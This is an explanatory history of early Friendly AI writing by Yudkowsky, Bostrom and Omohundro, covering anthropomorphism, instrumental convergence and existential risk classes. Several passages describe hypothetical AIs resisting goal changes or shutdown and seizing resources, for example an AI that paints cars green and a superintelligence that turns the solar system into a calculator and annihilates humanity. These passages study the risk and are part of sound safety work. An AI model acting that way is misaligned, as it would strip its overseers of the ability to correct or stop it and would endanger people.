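# How Friendly AI could fail: the early lists, 2001 to 2008

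## Friendly AI and the texts of 2001 to 2008

"Friendly AI" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an artificial intelligence whose goals reliably benefit humans, and for the study of how to build one. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher born in 1979, set out the idea in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an online text nearly as long as a book. It defines Friendly AI as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The capital F marks a technical term, which covers behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly, whatever mechanism inside the machine produces it. Copying the human instinct for friendship would be one of many possible designs.

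Between 2001 and 2008, Yudkowsky, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and a few others wrote the first lists of ways in which an attempt to build such an AI could go wrong. The builders in these texts usually mean well. Yudkowsky's glossary gives "Friendly AI" three senses: the field, an AI that someone designed to be Friendly, and an AI that currently is Friendly. In most of the failures, someone designed the AI to be Friendly, but it never was or has stopped being so.

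### Forerunners

Two older worries meet in this literature, one about goals and one about speed.

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, went further in 1984, in a passage that *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes at length. Minsky argued that giving a servant more freedom to choose the means exposes its master to more accidents. He doubted that masters clearly know their own wishes. He thought the final risk would come with goal-achieving programs designed to increase their own power, where "the slightest accident of careless design" could put the machine's goals ahead of ours.

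The worry about speed goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarises his 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then see further ways to improve, and would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a novelist and professor of computer science, popularised it in 1993 as the technological singularity.

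The Friendly AI texts are about a machine that has the wrong goal and also improves fast. People can switch off a slow machine with the wrong goal, and a fast-improving machine with the right goal would be welcome.

### Authors and readers

The first readers were on mailing lists. The Extropian list, running since 1991, brought together transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson took part. SL4, which Yudkowsky started in 2000, focused more narrowly on the Singularity. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, posted to the Extropian list, Yudkowsky (2001) announced a draft of his book for open comment and asked readers to check its FAQ before replying, since he had already heard so many of the questions.

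The publisher was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit organisation. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. For years the Institute did little besides support Yudkowsky's own research. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that the Institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just acquired its annual conference. Researchers had also told the Institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. Current copies of the 2001 and 2004 texts carry MIRI's name on the title page, although the Institute first published them under its old name.

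Yudkowsky later reached other readers through two outlets. One was Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning that launched in November 2006 and later became Hanson's own. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily. The other was *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), an Oxford University Press volume with chapters on nuclear war, biological weapons, global warming and other dangers. Yudkowsky wrote two of the chapters. AI was unlike the other dangers in the book. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) conceded that AI has no actuarial statistics like those for asteroid strikes and no precise, well-confirmed model like those that let physicists rule out a disaster, and he thought this made the risk more worrying.

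The *AI risk bibliography (draft)* lists two 2004 essays by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, one of them on a possible route to stably benevolent superhuman AI, and a book on catastrophe by the judge Richard Posner. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote the most detailed accounts of failure from this period.

### Chronology

- April to June 2001: Yudkowsky circulated a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* on 18 April and launched version 1.0 on 15 June, a design study that names failures as the design comes to them.
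- 2002: Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* classified the ways in which humanity could die out or permanently lose its prospects, a badly programmed superintelligence among them.
- 2003: Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that the goals which builders first give a superintelligence would be decisive.
- May 2004: Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.
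- 2004: the Singularity Institute put up a website, *3 Laws Unsafe*, against the idea that Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics would keep a real AI safe.
- June 2006 to July 2008: Yudkowsky circulated drafts of his two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, one on biases in judging risk and one on AI, and the volume came out on 3 July 2008.
- 2007 and 2008: on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky wrote separate posts on single mistakes, among them *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), on why a literal wish leaves out most of what the wisher wants.

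These were working papers, and Yudkowsky treated them as such. The 2004 text opens with a joke that it should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and he admits in an added note that it took two days. He replaced the 2001 book, *Creating Friendly AI*, after five years. In *Two draft papers*, the email that announced the draft chapters, Yudkowsky (2006) called the AI chapter the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from the book to it.

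That email went to eight addresses, most of them discussion lists for transhumanists or AI developers. Within two days Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher whose 2001 proposal the chapter criticises, objected on SL4. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that plenty of AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had picked Hibbard because Hibbard had published his.

### Basic terms

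A *goal system* is the part of an agent that determines which outcomes it acts to bring about. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mind that wants a wet sponge. It puts the sponge in water if it believes that water makes sponges wet, but sets the sponge on fire if it believes that fire does. The mind's actions depend on both its goal and its beliefs about the world, so an error in either can ruin the result.

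An agent holds a *supergoal* for its own sake and a *subgoal* only because it serves another goal. For example, a person opens the car door to get into the car, gets into the car to drive to work, drives to work to do the job, and does the job to make money. Someone who loses the car keys may take the train instead, without having to change the goals of doing the job and making money.

Yudkowsky also gives a numerical example of this relation. Suppose a mind scores doing A at 23.75 and not doing A at 8.94, so that A is worth 23.75 − 8.94 = 14.81 to it. An event E that has an 83% chance of leading to A then inherits a value of 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If the score for doing A later falls to 19, A is worth only 10.06 and E's value drops to 8.35, without anyone editing E. This is why a mistaken subgoal tends to correct itself once the agent learns more about the world. A supergoal doesn't inherit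 its value from another goal, so better knowledge of the world does not by itself correct a mistaken one, and many of the failures on the early lists result from this.

A *seed AI* is an AI that can understand and improve its own design. The nearest thing to an example in 2001 was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that consisted mostly of rules of thumb, including rules for changing rules. For instance, it changed "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". Yudkowsky regarded Eurisko as a first attempt at a seed AI that fell far short because it lacked general intelligence.

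A *superintelligence* is a mind far more capable than any human in practically every field. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, doesn't qualify because it could only play chess.

An *optimization process* is a system that hits small targets in large spaces of possibilities. Biological evolution is one, though it has no mind. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter illustrates the idea with a drive to the airport. A visitor being driven through a strange city by a local friend cannot predict a single turn, but can predict with confidence that the car will end up at the airport. Similarly, someone facing a very capable AI would be unable to foresee its moves but able to foresee roughly where they lead, provided they know what the AI is aiming for.

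The term also has fewer unwanted associations than "intelligence". Muehlhauser and Helm point out that people associate intelligence with good traits, such as honesty, and tend to assume that more intelligence brings more of those traits. By 2004 Yudkowsky was saying that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "Friendly AI", which he still used.

### Rapid self-improvement and irreversible failure

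Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took seriously the possibility that an AI, once able to improve itself, would pass human ability quickly. Yudkowsky's name for the extreme case was a "hard takeoff", a rise from human level or below to superintelligence within days or hours. Yudkowsky thought this the most likely scenario, but he also gave a reason to plan for it that does not depend on its being likely. Someone forecasting the revenue of a toll bridge is being cautious if they assume half the expected traffic. The engineer of the same bridge is being cautious if they assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He applied the same contrast to AI:

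| Question | Cautious forecast | Cautious safety design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How fast does the AI pass human level? | Over months or years | In weeks or hours |
| Who makes the improvements? | The AI, slowly and with human help | The AI alone |
| Does it need human cooperation? | Yes, to succeed and survive | No, it has advanced nanotechnology of its own |
| What if the first version goes wrong? | Someone pulls the plug | The first version must contain no unrecoverable error |

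The last row follows from the ones above it. If the AI improves itself in hours, nobody has time to study one version and fix the next. If it ends up with nearly absolute physical power, nobody can force a correction on it either. An AI that regards its supergoals as correct by definition also has a motive to resist changes to them, because under changed supergoals it would do less of what it now aims at. Yudkowsky therefore distinguished an ordinary *failure of Friendliness* from a catastrophic one. An ordinary failure is a mistake that leads an otherwise Friendly AI into unFriendly acts and that it may recover from, while a catastrophic failure disables or bypasses the means of recovery.

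He supported this by comparing the stakes. An AI that runs a city's traffic could harm a few million people, while one with nanotechnology could harm billions. By strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the larger harm deserves as much planning as the certainty of the smaller one. He said that he was not a strict arithmetical utilitarian and meant the calculation as a qualitative point. He also granted that engineers can make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible to solve.

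Hanson disputed the speed, expecting slower and more gradual growth. He and Yudkowsky debated this on Overcoming Bias in 2008, and MIRI later published their exchanges as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). If growth were gradual, people would see weaker systems fail first, and a single system would not necessarily gain overwhelming power. The point about resistance to changed goals still holds, though, because it depends on how the AI treats its supergoals and not on how fast it grew.

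### How far the texts are taxonomies

The 2001 text comes closest to a catalogue of AI failures. Yudkowsky tagged them "FoF", for failure of Friendliness. The contents list he posted that April has five such entries. Two are on wireheading (valuing the internal indicator of success instead of success itself), and another is on "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal overrides the supergoal it was meant to serve. The glossary of the finished version has more.

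The entries overlap, however. One entry, the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", describes an AI that is ordered to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into computing hardware, and exterminates humanity along the way. Yudkowsky, who recalled hearing this version from Minsky, filed its variants under both subgoal stomp and the "Devil's Contract" problem, where an AI follows the letter of an order but misses its spirit. He also did not mean the labels as a complete list. They appear within design chapters, next to the feature meant to prevent each failure, because he thought programmer error was nearly certain and wanted an architecture that could recover from it.

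He was also more hopeful in 2001 than the catalogue suggests. He wanted the builders to be able to say afterwards that they had won "cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin". Yudkowsky (2008) later wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that even after he had accepted Friendly AI as a consideration, he "didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure".

Bostrom's 2002 paper classifies threats to humanity in general, with AI as one cause among many. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter divides failures into technical (the AI does not work as its builders think) and philosophical (the builders aimed at the wrong thing). He called the division informal and the categories fuzzy, and one project can make both errors. The blog posts each discuss a single mistake, often one that somebody had recently made in an argument, so readers who want a taxonomy have to assemble it themselves.

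## Expecting human motives in machines

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky spent a chapter on anthropomorphism before discussing any design. Anthropomorphism is the habit of expecting human traits, above all motives, in something that is not human. He called it "the curse of futurists" and blamed films for teaching people to worry about resentful machines that rebel against their masters. People who expect resentment will build restraints against it, and may overlook failures that don't involve resentment.

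His argument goes as follows:

1. Human motives such as anger, selfishness and affection are complex adaptations, with many parts that natural selection assembled because they helped our ancestors reproduce.
2. Complex adaptations do not appear in a program unless something puts them there.
3. So an AI has neither human vices nor human kindness by default.

The Singularity Institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), compares the sudden appearance of the machinery behind human motives in source code to pepperoni pizzas growing on palm trees. It also argues that builders who assume an AI has human vices will guard against the wrong malfunctions, while those who assume it has human virtues won't do the work of putting them in.

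### Retaliation

Yudkowsky's main example is a punch in the nose. When someone punches a human, adrenaline flows and the hands form fists before the victim has decided anything. A young AI has no such reflex and might just conclude that it shouldn't stand in that spot again. If it knew a little about people, it might consider whether the punch was necessary and whether it ought to punch itself every so often.

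To decide to hit back, the AI would need several further ideas. It would have to realise that the human meant to do damage and that the target was the AI itself, which isn't obvious to a machine without a human sense of self. Suppose a traffic-control AI needs at least 512 GB of memory to model congestion, and a vandal removes 1 GB. The AI can tell that its traffic model will suffer, but it has no reason to guess that the vandal hates the AI rather than its memory chips. It would also need the concept of an opponent, which it might learn from chess, and the concept of deterrence, which is that people attack less when they expect retaliation. Even then, it would have to judge that hitting back was worthwhile when onlookers were ready to destroy any machine that strikes a human.

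Yudkowsky expected that a real AI would have read enough on the internet to know that humans retaliate. But knowing this is different from feeling an urge to do it. Retaliation would only be a subgoal, which the AI would drop whenever it stopped serving the supergoal.

People often objected that if hitting back is sometimes useful, the AI will turn it into an instinct, because instincts are faster. Yudkowsky answered that people need such instincts because the brain's synapses run at only about 200 ticks a second, which leaves no time in a fight for a long chain of reasoning. A processor running at two billion ticks a second can work out the decision afresh each time with almost no delay. He guessed that an instinct would make the AI 0.01% faster, or perhaps 1%. But it would also sometimes make the AI hit back when this damaged its own supergoals, so an AI that judged the instinct by those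 supergoals would reject it.

This reply assumes that the AI consults its supergoals before it changes itself. The design Yudkowsky had in mind worked this way, but an AI built differently might not.

### Selfishness and self-serving beliefs

Yudkowsky thought the absence of selfishness was "perhaps the single most fundamental difference" between a human and a Friendly AI. Natural selection acts mostly on individuals, so every human has goals built around an "I", but an AI's goals need not have any centre. He imagined pointing at a young AI and saying "Look at that!", and the AI turning around to see what was behind it. Such an AI might still maintain its parts without valuing them for their own sake, much as people look after a computer they need for work.

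This matters for safety because it changes what the builders have to do. If every mind were selfish, they would have to suppress the selfishness, and Yudkowsky thought that suppression would never hold in a mind able to modify itself. If evolution added selfishness, they can leave it out. He argued for the second view on the grounds that if self-concern simply came from having a goal system that can refer to itself, we would expect the goal system to value itself. But a human goal system values the whole human, as we would expect if evolution added self-concern, because the whole human is what reproduces.

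Some people proposed giving AIs self-interest, arguing that competition makes human societies efficient. Yudkowsky replied that unselfish AIs could trade and compete with each other wherever this got better results, and could also cooperate in ways that selfish AIs could not. He added that other instincts limit human selfishness, while an AI with self-interest as its only supergoal would be selfish in the way a bacterium is.

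He gave a similar account of self-serving beliefs. Imagine four equally competent people who want to be chief of a tribe:

- One says openly that he wants the perks.
- One wants to serve the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone else.
- One wants to serve the tribe and honestly, but wrongly, believes that he would do far better than the others.
- One wants the perks and lies, promising to do better than the others.

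People who sincerely overrate themselves gather the most support, because they can make grand promises without giving themselves away as liars. Over many generations, evolution favours them. AIs would evolve the same bias only in a population where they competed politically, could lie, and had something like faces that showed how strongly they believed what they said. Without that history, Yudkowsky argued, an AI is as likely to slant its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in a puddle as in favour of itself. He did allow that a malfunction, such as wireheading, is more likely to affect something inside the AI than a tadpole.

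The story of the four candidates is open to doubt. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky (2008) repeated the claim that people argue more persuasively for what they honestly believe. The commenter Michael Vassar replied that research on deception had largely refuted this, since most people detect lies at about chance. If so, a liar should be as persuasive as a self-deceiver. This only slightly weakens the argument about AI, because a program written from scratch doesn't share the history that produced the bias in humans, whatever that history was.

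### Why people expect human minds

The chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks* explains why people make this mistake so easily. It starts with a calculation about genes. Suppose an adaptation has ten necessary parts, each of which depends on a different gene, and half the population carries each gene. If the genes are independent, the share of organisms with the complete adaptation is

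(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

Selection can only weakly favor an adaptation that works in one organism out of a thousand. If 99% of the population carried each gene it needs, about 90% would have the complete adaptation. So a new gene that depends on older ones is a reliable advantage only once nearly everyone has the older ones. Complex machinery in a sexually reproducing species must therefore be close to universal, and individuals can differ only in smaller ways. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings.

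Yudkowsky applied this to emotions. People in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. Evolutionary psychologists call this the psychic unity of humankind. The only powerful intelligences our ancestors met were other humans, so they could predict an intelligence's behavior by imagining themselves in its place. This worked so well that people do it without noticing, even with things that are nothing like them. In the film *The Matrix*, the artificial Agent Smith is cool and expressionless at first, but his face shows the human expression for disgust when he talks about his disgust with humanity.

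Yudkowsky cited an experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil (1996) as evidence that the habit survives people's stated beliefs. Their subjects firmly professed that God could be in several places and attend to many things at once. But when they retold or answered questions about stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing after another. Another group got the same stories with God replaced by a superintelligent computer named "Uncomp", whose sensors and effectors covered every square centimetre of the earth. These subjects also described the computer as humanlike, though significantly less so than the first group described God.

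The experiment supports the claim that people picture an AI as humanlike even when they know better. But as Yudkowsky describes it, the subjects made mistakes about location and attention. He worried mainly about mistakes regarding motives, and for those he relied on examples.

One example comes from the covers of old science fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably saw the woman's attractiveness as a property of hers, independent of who was looking, and never reasoned that giant insects must find women attractive. Yudkowsky classed this as a case of what the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy, the mistake of treating a fact about one's own mind as a fact about the object.

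The artist may repeat the mistake in another form after it is pointed out. He might answer that an intelligent alien would notice that human skin is softer than an exoskeleton, and would use its technology to make itself prefer soft skin. Yudkowsky called this a "fallacy-at-one-remove". The artist no longer assumes that the alien has human tastes, but he assumes that it would want to acquire them. An alien that likes exoskeletons has no reason to want this. An author who argues at length for a humanlike conclusion has many chances to assume a human motive in this way.

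### Mind design space and the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy

Yudkowsky proposed imagining a map of all possible minds, which he called *mind design space*, to replace the picture of an AI as a strange sort of person. A tiny circle in one corner contains all humans, and a slightly larger circle contains all biological life with minds. The rest of the map is other kinds of minds. The map sits inside the still larger space of optimization processes, which includes natural selection. Yudkowsky returned to the idea in a 2008 blog post, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. He wrote that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a human resembles a petunia.

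The map is a reason to doubt any statement about what "AIs" will want. Yudkowsky compared building a Friendly AI to designing a bridge. Nobody can say whether an arbitrary structure will hold a 30-ton truck, so engineers choose a design they understand well enough to be sure of. Similarly, the builders of a Friendly AI need to find one particular design whose effects they can predict, and a general theory of what machines want would not give them that.

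The map shows that very alien minds are possible, but it can't show which minds people are likely to build, because builders do not pick points on it at random. If their methods tend to produce minds near the human circle, the size of the rest of the map matters much less.

Yudkowsky also named an error that skips the question of motive altogether, the *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*. Someone observes that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This leaves out whether the superintelligence would want to bake any. He found the same gap in more serious arguments, on both sides:

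| What a powerful AI could do | What people conclude |
| --- | --- |
| Overcome all resistance and wipe out humanity | We should not build it |
| Invent medicines that save millions of lives | We should build it |
| Do every job better than a human | People will have nothing left to do |

Each conclusion needs the extra premise that the AI would decide to act that way. Yudkowsky found the same fallacy in the common objection that Friendly AI is impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. The ability to change its motives does not give an AI a motive to do so. He said he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

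He admitted that dividing capability from motive is itself a little anthropomorphic, since not every optimization process has a separate part for each. Natural selection, for instance, has no part that wants anything.

### Wade's flour beetles

Yudkowsky recommended evolutionary biology as practice for thinking about AI, because natural selection produces things that look purposeful without having human purposes. His favourite example was an error biologists made before 1966. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) describes how Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee, J. L. Brereton and others believed that predators restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey.

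The trouble is that a fox which breeds without restraint leaves more offspring than a fox which holds back. The biologists' answer was group selection. If foxes live in mostly separate groups, the restrained groups should be less likely to starve, and should send out more migrants to settle the land that starved groups leave empty. This can work, but only if

C/B < F_ST,

where C is what restraint costs the fox that practises it, B is the benefit to its neighbours, and F_ST measures how closely related neighbours are compared with the population at large. For example, if restraint costs 3% of a fox's fitness and gives neighbours a benefit of 30%, F_ST has to be above 0.1. Otherwise too much of the uneaten prey goes to the cubs of foxes that didn't hold back.

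Yudkowsky cited a simulation to show how narrow the conditions are under which altruism survives. Altruists and selfish individuals coexisted when altruism reduced an individual's fitness by 3%, purely altruistic groups were twice as fit as purely selfish ones, each group had 25 members, and migrants from other groups replaced 20% of those who died. Selfishness took over completely when the group size rose to 50 or the fitness reduction rose to 6%. It took over completely or nearly so when the benefit of altruism was halved.

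The biologist Michael Wade later created the conditions for group selection in the laboratory. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (Wade 1976), he applied selection to whole populations of flour beetles every 37 days. He selected some lines for large numbers of adults and others for small numbers, and used a control series to see the effect of selection among individuals alone. After nine rounds, the lines selected for large populations averaged 178 beetles and the lines selected for small ones averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, a later paper on artificial evolution.

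According to Yudkowsky, the adult beetles in the small populations had adapted to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of learning restraint.

Group selection worked in this experiment and changed population size greatly in both directions, but people had guessed wrong about how a population would become small. The experiment is a less direct test of the original claim about predators, since selecting for small populations isn't quite the same as letting famine remove the large ones. Biologists still argue about how much group selection matters in nature, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that the idea had revived in a different mathematical form.

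In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky suggests that nobody foresaw cannibalism because of a mistake that came before any reasoning about evolution. The brain searches for solutions its owner would like and, for efficiency, skips most of the others. A person whose tribe is running short of food may think of limiting families to one child, but not of having as many children as possible and eating the neighbours' daughters. Natural selection does not search in that order, and cannibalism is the easy solution for it to reach. The biologists started with an outcome they found beautiful and then looked for reasons why nature would produce it.

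A commenter, J Thomas, objected that humans short of resources had often enslaved their neighbours and stopped them from having children, instead of limiting their own families. He thought Yudkowsky had applied anthropomorphic optimism to humans. Yudkowsky answered that he had never claimed that no human would think of this ugly option, only that it wouldn't occur to his readers and hadn't occurred to the biologists. He added that anthropomorphism is usually "1st-World-o-morphism".

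Similarly, people who give an AI a goal will tend to imagine it reaching that goal in ways they would approve of. Another commenter found this terrifying because it seemed to taint everyone's judgement. Yudkowsky replied that bridges stay up despite this. He wanted a mathematics of Friendly AI that made precise predictions, and thought people could discard all vaguely optimistic arguments about how friendly a given design would be.

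### Drives without instincts

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of all kinds are likely to have certain "basic drives", which is a reason to expect some familiar behaviour from machines after all. Bostrom (2012) reports in *The Superintelligent Will* that Omohundro meant by this "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom develops the same idea, which he calls *instrumental convergence*, arguing that many different agents are likely to adopt some of the same subgoals because those subgoals help with almost any final goal.

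Self-preservation is the simplest case. An agent whose goal extends into the future can keep working towards it if the agent still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. For a similar reason, it will tend to protect its goal from change. It will also tend to acquire resources, since more energy and material would help it achieve almost any goal.

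An AI without evolved instincts or any other human psychology can still resist being switched off because it has worked out that it can't finish its task otherwise. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a human-like inner urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to file them.

Yudkowsky had conceded much of this in 2001. He wrote that any sufficiently intelligent AI would discover the value of cooperating with its approximate equals, whether it wanted to help people, exterminate them or build a 200-foot cheesecake. An AI with a broken toe would avoid putting weight on it, because a worse fracture would make it harder to cross rooms. *What is Friendly AI?* describes an AI whose supergoal is to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI resists having its goal changed, because it would then paint fewer cars green.

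But he underrated how far such subgoals reach. His usual reply to worries about selfish behaviour was that a Friendly AI would only do a thing when it served the Friendliness supergoal. This is reassuring only if the AI has the right supergoal. With the wrong one, it may protect itself and take what it needs, much as a selfish AI would, although it is not selfish in the human sense. *What is Friendly AI?* compares imposing restraints on an AI to charging at a locked door only to find it ajar, because the AI does not resist. But the car painter in the same article does resist, so the comparison holds only if the builders have already got the goal system right.

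In August 2008, in the comments on *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, a commenter called Roko suggested that there might be objective values that many kinds of mind would come to share. Yudkowsky replied that a machine that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to make cheesecakes would share the subgoals of surviving and capturing all the resources in the universe, but each would prefer the other dead.

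Instrumental convergence also supplies part of the motive missing from the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. "It could take all the resources, so it will" is a bad argument if nothing more is known about the AI, but a better one if taking resources would serve almost any goal the AI might have. The strength of the motive still depends on the AI's particular goal and situation, and on what it would risk by trying.

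Bostrom's analysis also leaves some room for a more hopeful outcome. In 2001 Yudkowsky had distinguished cooperation that benefits an agent from loyalty that lasts after the benefit ends, and argued that only the first would arise in minds of all kinds. He therefore thought AIs might cooperate with humans while the two were roughly equal in power and stop once they were not. Bostrom points out that an agent can sometimes gain by changing its own final goals. If others can inspect those goals, an agent may get better deals by making it a final goal to keep its promises. That could produce lasting loyalty without evolution or a programmer putting it there. But people would have to be able to check the agent's goals, and the agent would have to need their trust.

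### Machines trained on human writing

In 2001 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would design an AI's goal system and then fill it with content. Developers of language models instead train a model to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it written by humans, and then train it further to behave as they want. Although no programmer writes an instinct for retaliation, the text includes many examples of people retaliating and explaining why, and a model can't predict such text well without learning some of the pattern.

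This weakens the claim that complex human motives do not appear in code unless something puts them there. The claim is still strictly true, because the training text puts them there. But Yudkowsky used it to conclude that builders would get human motives only by deliberately creating them, and that no longer follows. His account of where human motives came from is unaffected. Whether an AI has human vices or human kindness "by default" now depends on what it learned in training, and finding out requires examining the system.

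He came close to describing this possibility in a footnote. A fairly stupid AI, he wrote, might quickly retrieve the idea of punching back from its memories of human literature. He considered such an AI dangerous because it would have so little sense of context that it might just as well try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse them of not loving it any more. An AI could copy human responses without the other instincts that keep them in proportion.

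Bostrom's 2012 paper listed inheritance as one way to predict what a superintelligence would want, because a detailed copy of a human brain might keep the original person's motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Training on text is a looser kind of inheritance. A model learns from what people wrote, not from their brains, so it can talk much like a human while working quite differently inside. Predicting what an angry person will say takes some understanding of anger, which is different from being angry.

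The opposite mistake is to think that an AI must behave like a simple machine. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this "mechanomorphism" and blames it for people's past confidence that computers could never draw pictures people would find beautiful. *What is Friendly AI?* had already described the same mistake in 2001, before it had this name, when it complained about people who expected a real AI to behave like Windows 98.

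The same behaviour in a language model can have two different causes. A model that tries to avoid being shut down may have worked out that it cannot complete its task otherwise, as Omohundro's argument would predict. Or it may be following a pattern from human writing, in which people and fictional machines fight for their lives. One way to tell these apart is to offer the model a replacement that has the same goal and is at least as able to pursue it. Bostrom notes that software agents can make exact copies of themselves, so the survival of any one copy need not matter much to them. A model that resists only for the sake of its task should accept the replacement. If it keeps resisting, either it has picked up something more like the human attachment to one's own life or it doesn't believe the offer.

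## Misaligned superintelligence in Bostrom's classification of risks

Yudkowsky wrote his 2001 book as a design for an AI, and named failures as he came to the features meant to prevent them. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) instead listed everything he could think of that might end humanity or ruin its future, from nuclear war to hostile aliens. A superintelligence with the wrong goals appears on his list twice, because it might kill everyone or leave people alive in a far worse future than they could have had.

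### Four classes of disaster

Bostrom first sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An *existential risk* is global and terminal, meaning that it would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

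The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom therefore counted a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, however horrible, as endurable for humanity as a whole.

He then divided existential disasters into four classes. Three of the definitions use the word "posthuman", which refers to a future in which technology has taken people far beyond present human abilities.

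| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples | Where superintelligence comes in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Nuclear war | Badly programmed superintelligence |
| Crunch | Humans live on but can never become posthuman | Exhausted natural resources | Not listed |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable | One uploaded human mind takes over | Flawed superintelligence, or a small group that controls the first one |
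| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses what we value | Evolution erodes our core values | Not listed |

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. An engineered virus came fifth. He offered the ranking as a starting point for discussion and did not give a separate probability for AI. His subjective opinion was that putting the total probability of existential disaster below 25% would be misguided.

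### Extinction and a narrowed future

The two entries for a superintelligence with bad goals differ mainly in whether anybody survives. In both, the builders mistakenly give the AI faulty goals and it acts on them. An AI whose goal has nothing to do with people may kill them as a side effect, whereas an AI told to keep people calm might keep them alive and sedated forever.

Taken literally, the definition of a bang doesn't fit an AI that kills everyone, because the AI is also an intelligence that began on Earth. But Bostrom wrote in the entry that the AI would annihilate humankind, so he evidently meant human extinction.

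Shrieks are harder to identify, because people have to agree on what is desirable before they can say that a future contains too little of it. Bostrom acknowledged this and gave an example. If much of what makes a posthuman future desirable is that people alive today take part in it, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, unless medicine or the freezing of bodies had saved most of them. He left open the question of what is desirable, but he thought some scenarios would count as shrieks on almost any reasonable view, including flawed superintelligence.

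Bangs also involve a value judgement, since extinction is a disaster only if being alive is no worse than not existing. But far more people accept that judgement than agree on which posthuman future is best.

### How a subgoal becomes a supergoal

Bostrom gave one example of how a superintelligence could end up with such goals. Its builders might "mistakenly elevate a subgoal to the status of a supergoal". In his illustration, an AI told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. This is similar to the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe in Yudkowsky's 2001 book.

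People usually want a problem solved for some further reason, such as designing a safer aircraft, so solving it is only a subgoal. An AI with human benefit as its supergoal would have no reason to pursue an answer that left nobody alive to use it. But if the builders make "solve this problem" the supergoal, the AI has no higher goal to weigh against the harm to people. It would then have reason to turn the planets into processors, because more processors make a solution quicker or more likely.

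This can happen without the AI misunderstanding anything. It may know that the person who asked would object, but its goal gives it no reason to care.

Bostrom added the condition that the AI's intellectual advantage must give it the power to do all this. If the same AI were confined to a university's computers and had no way of getting more computers, it would just work on the problem.

### Why the first goal matters so much

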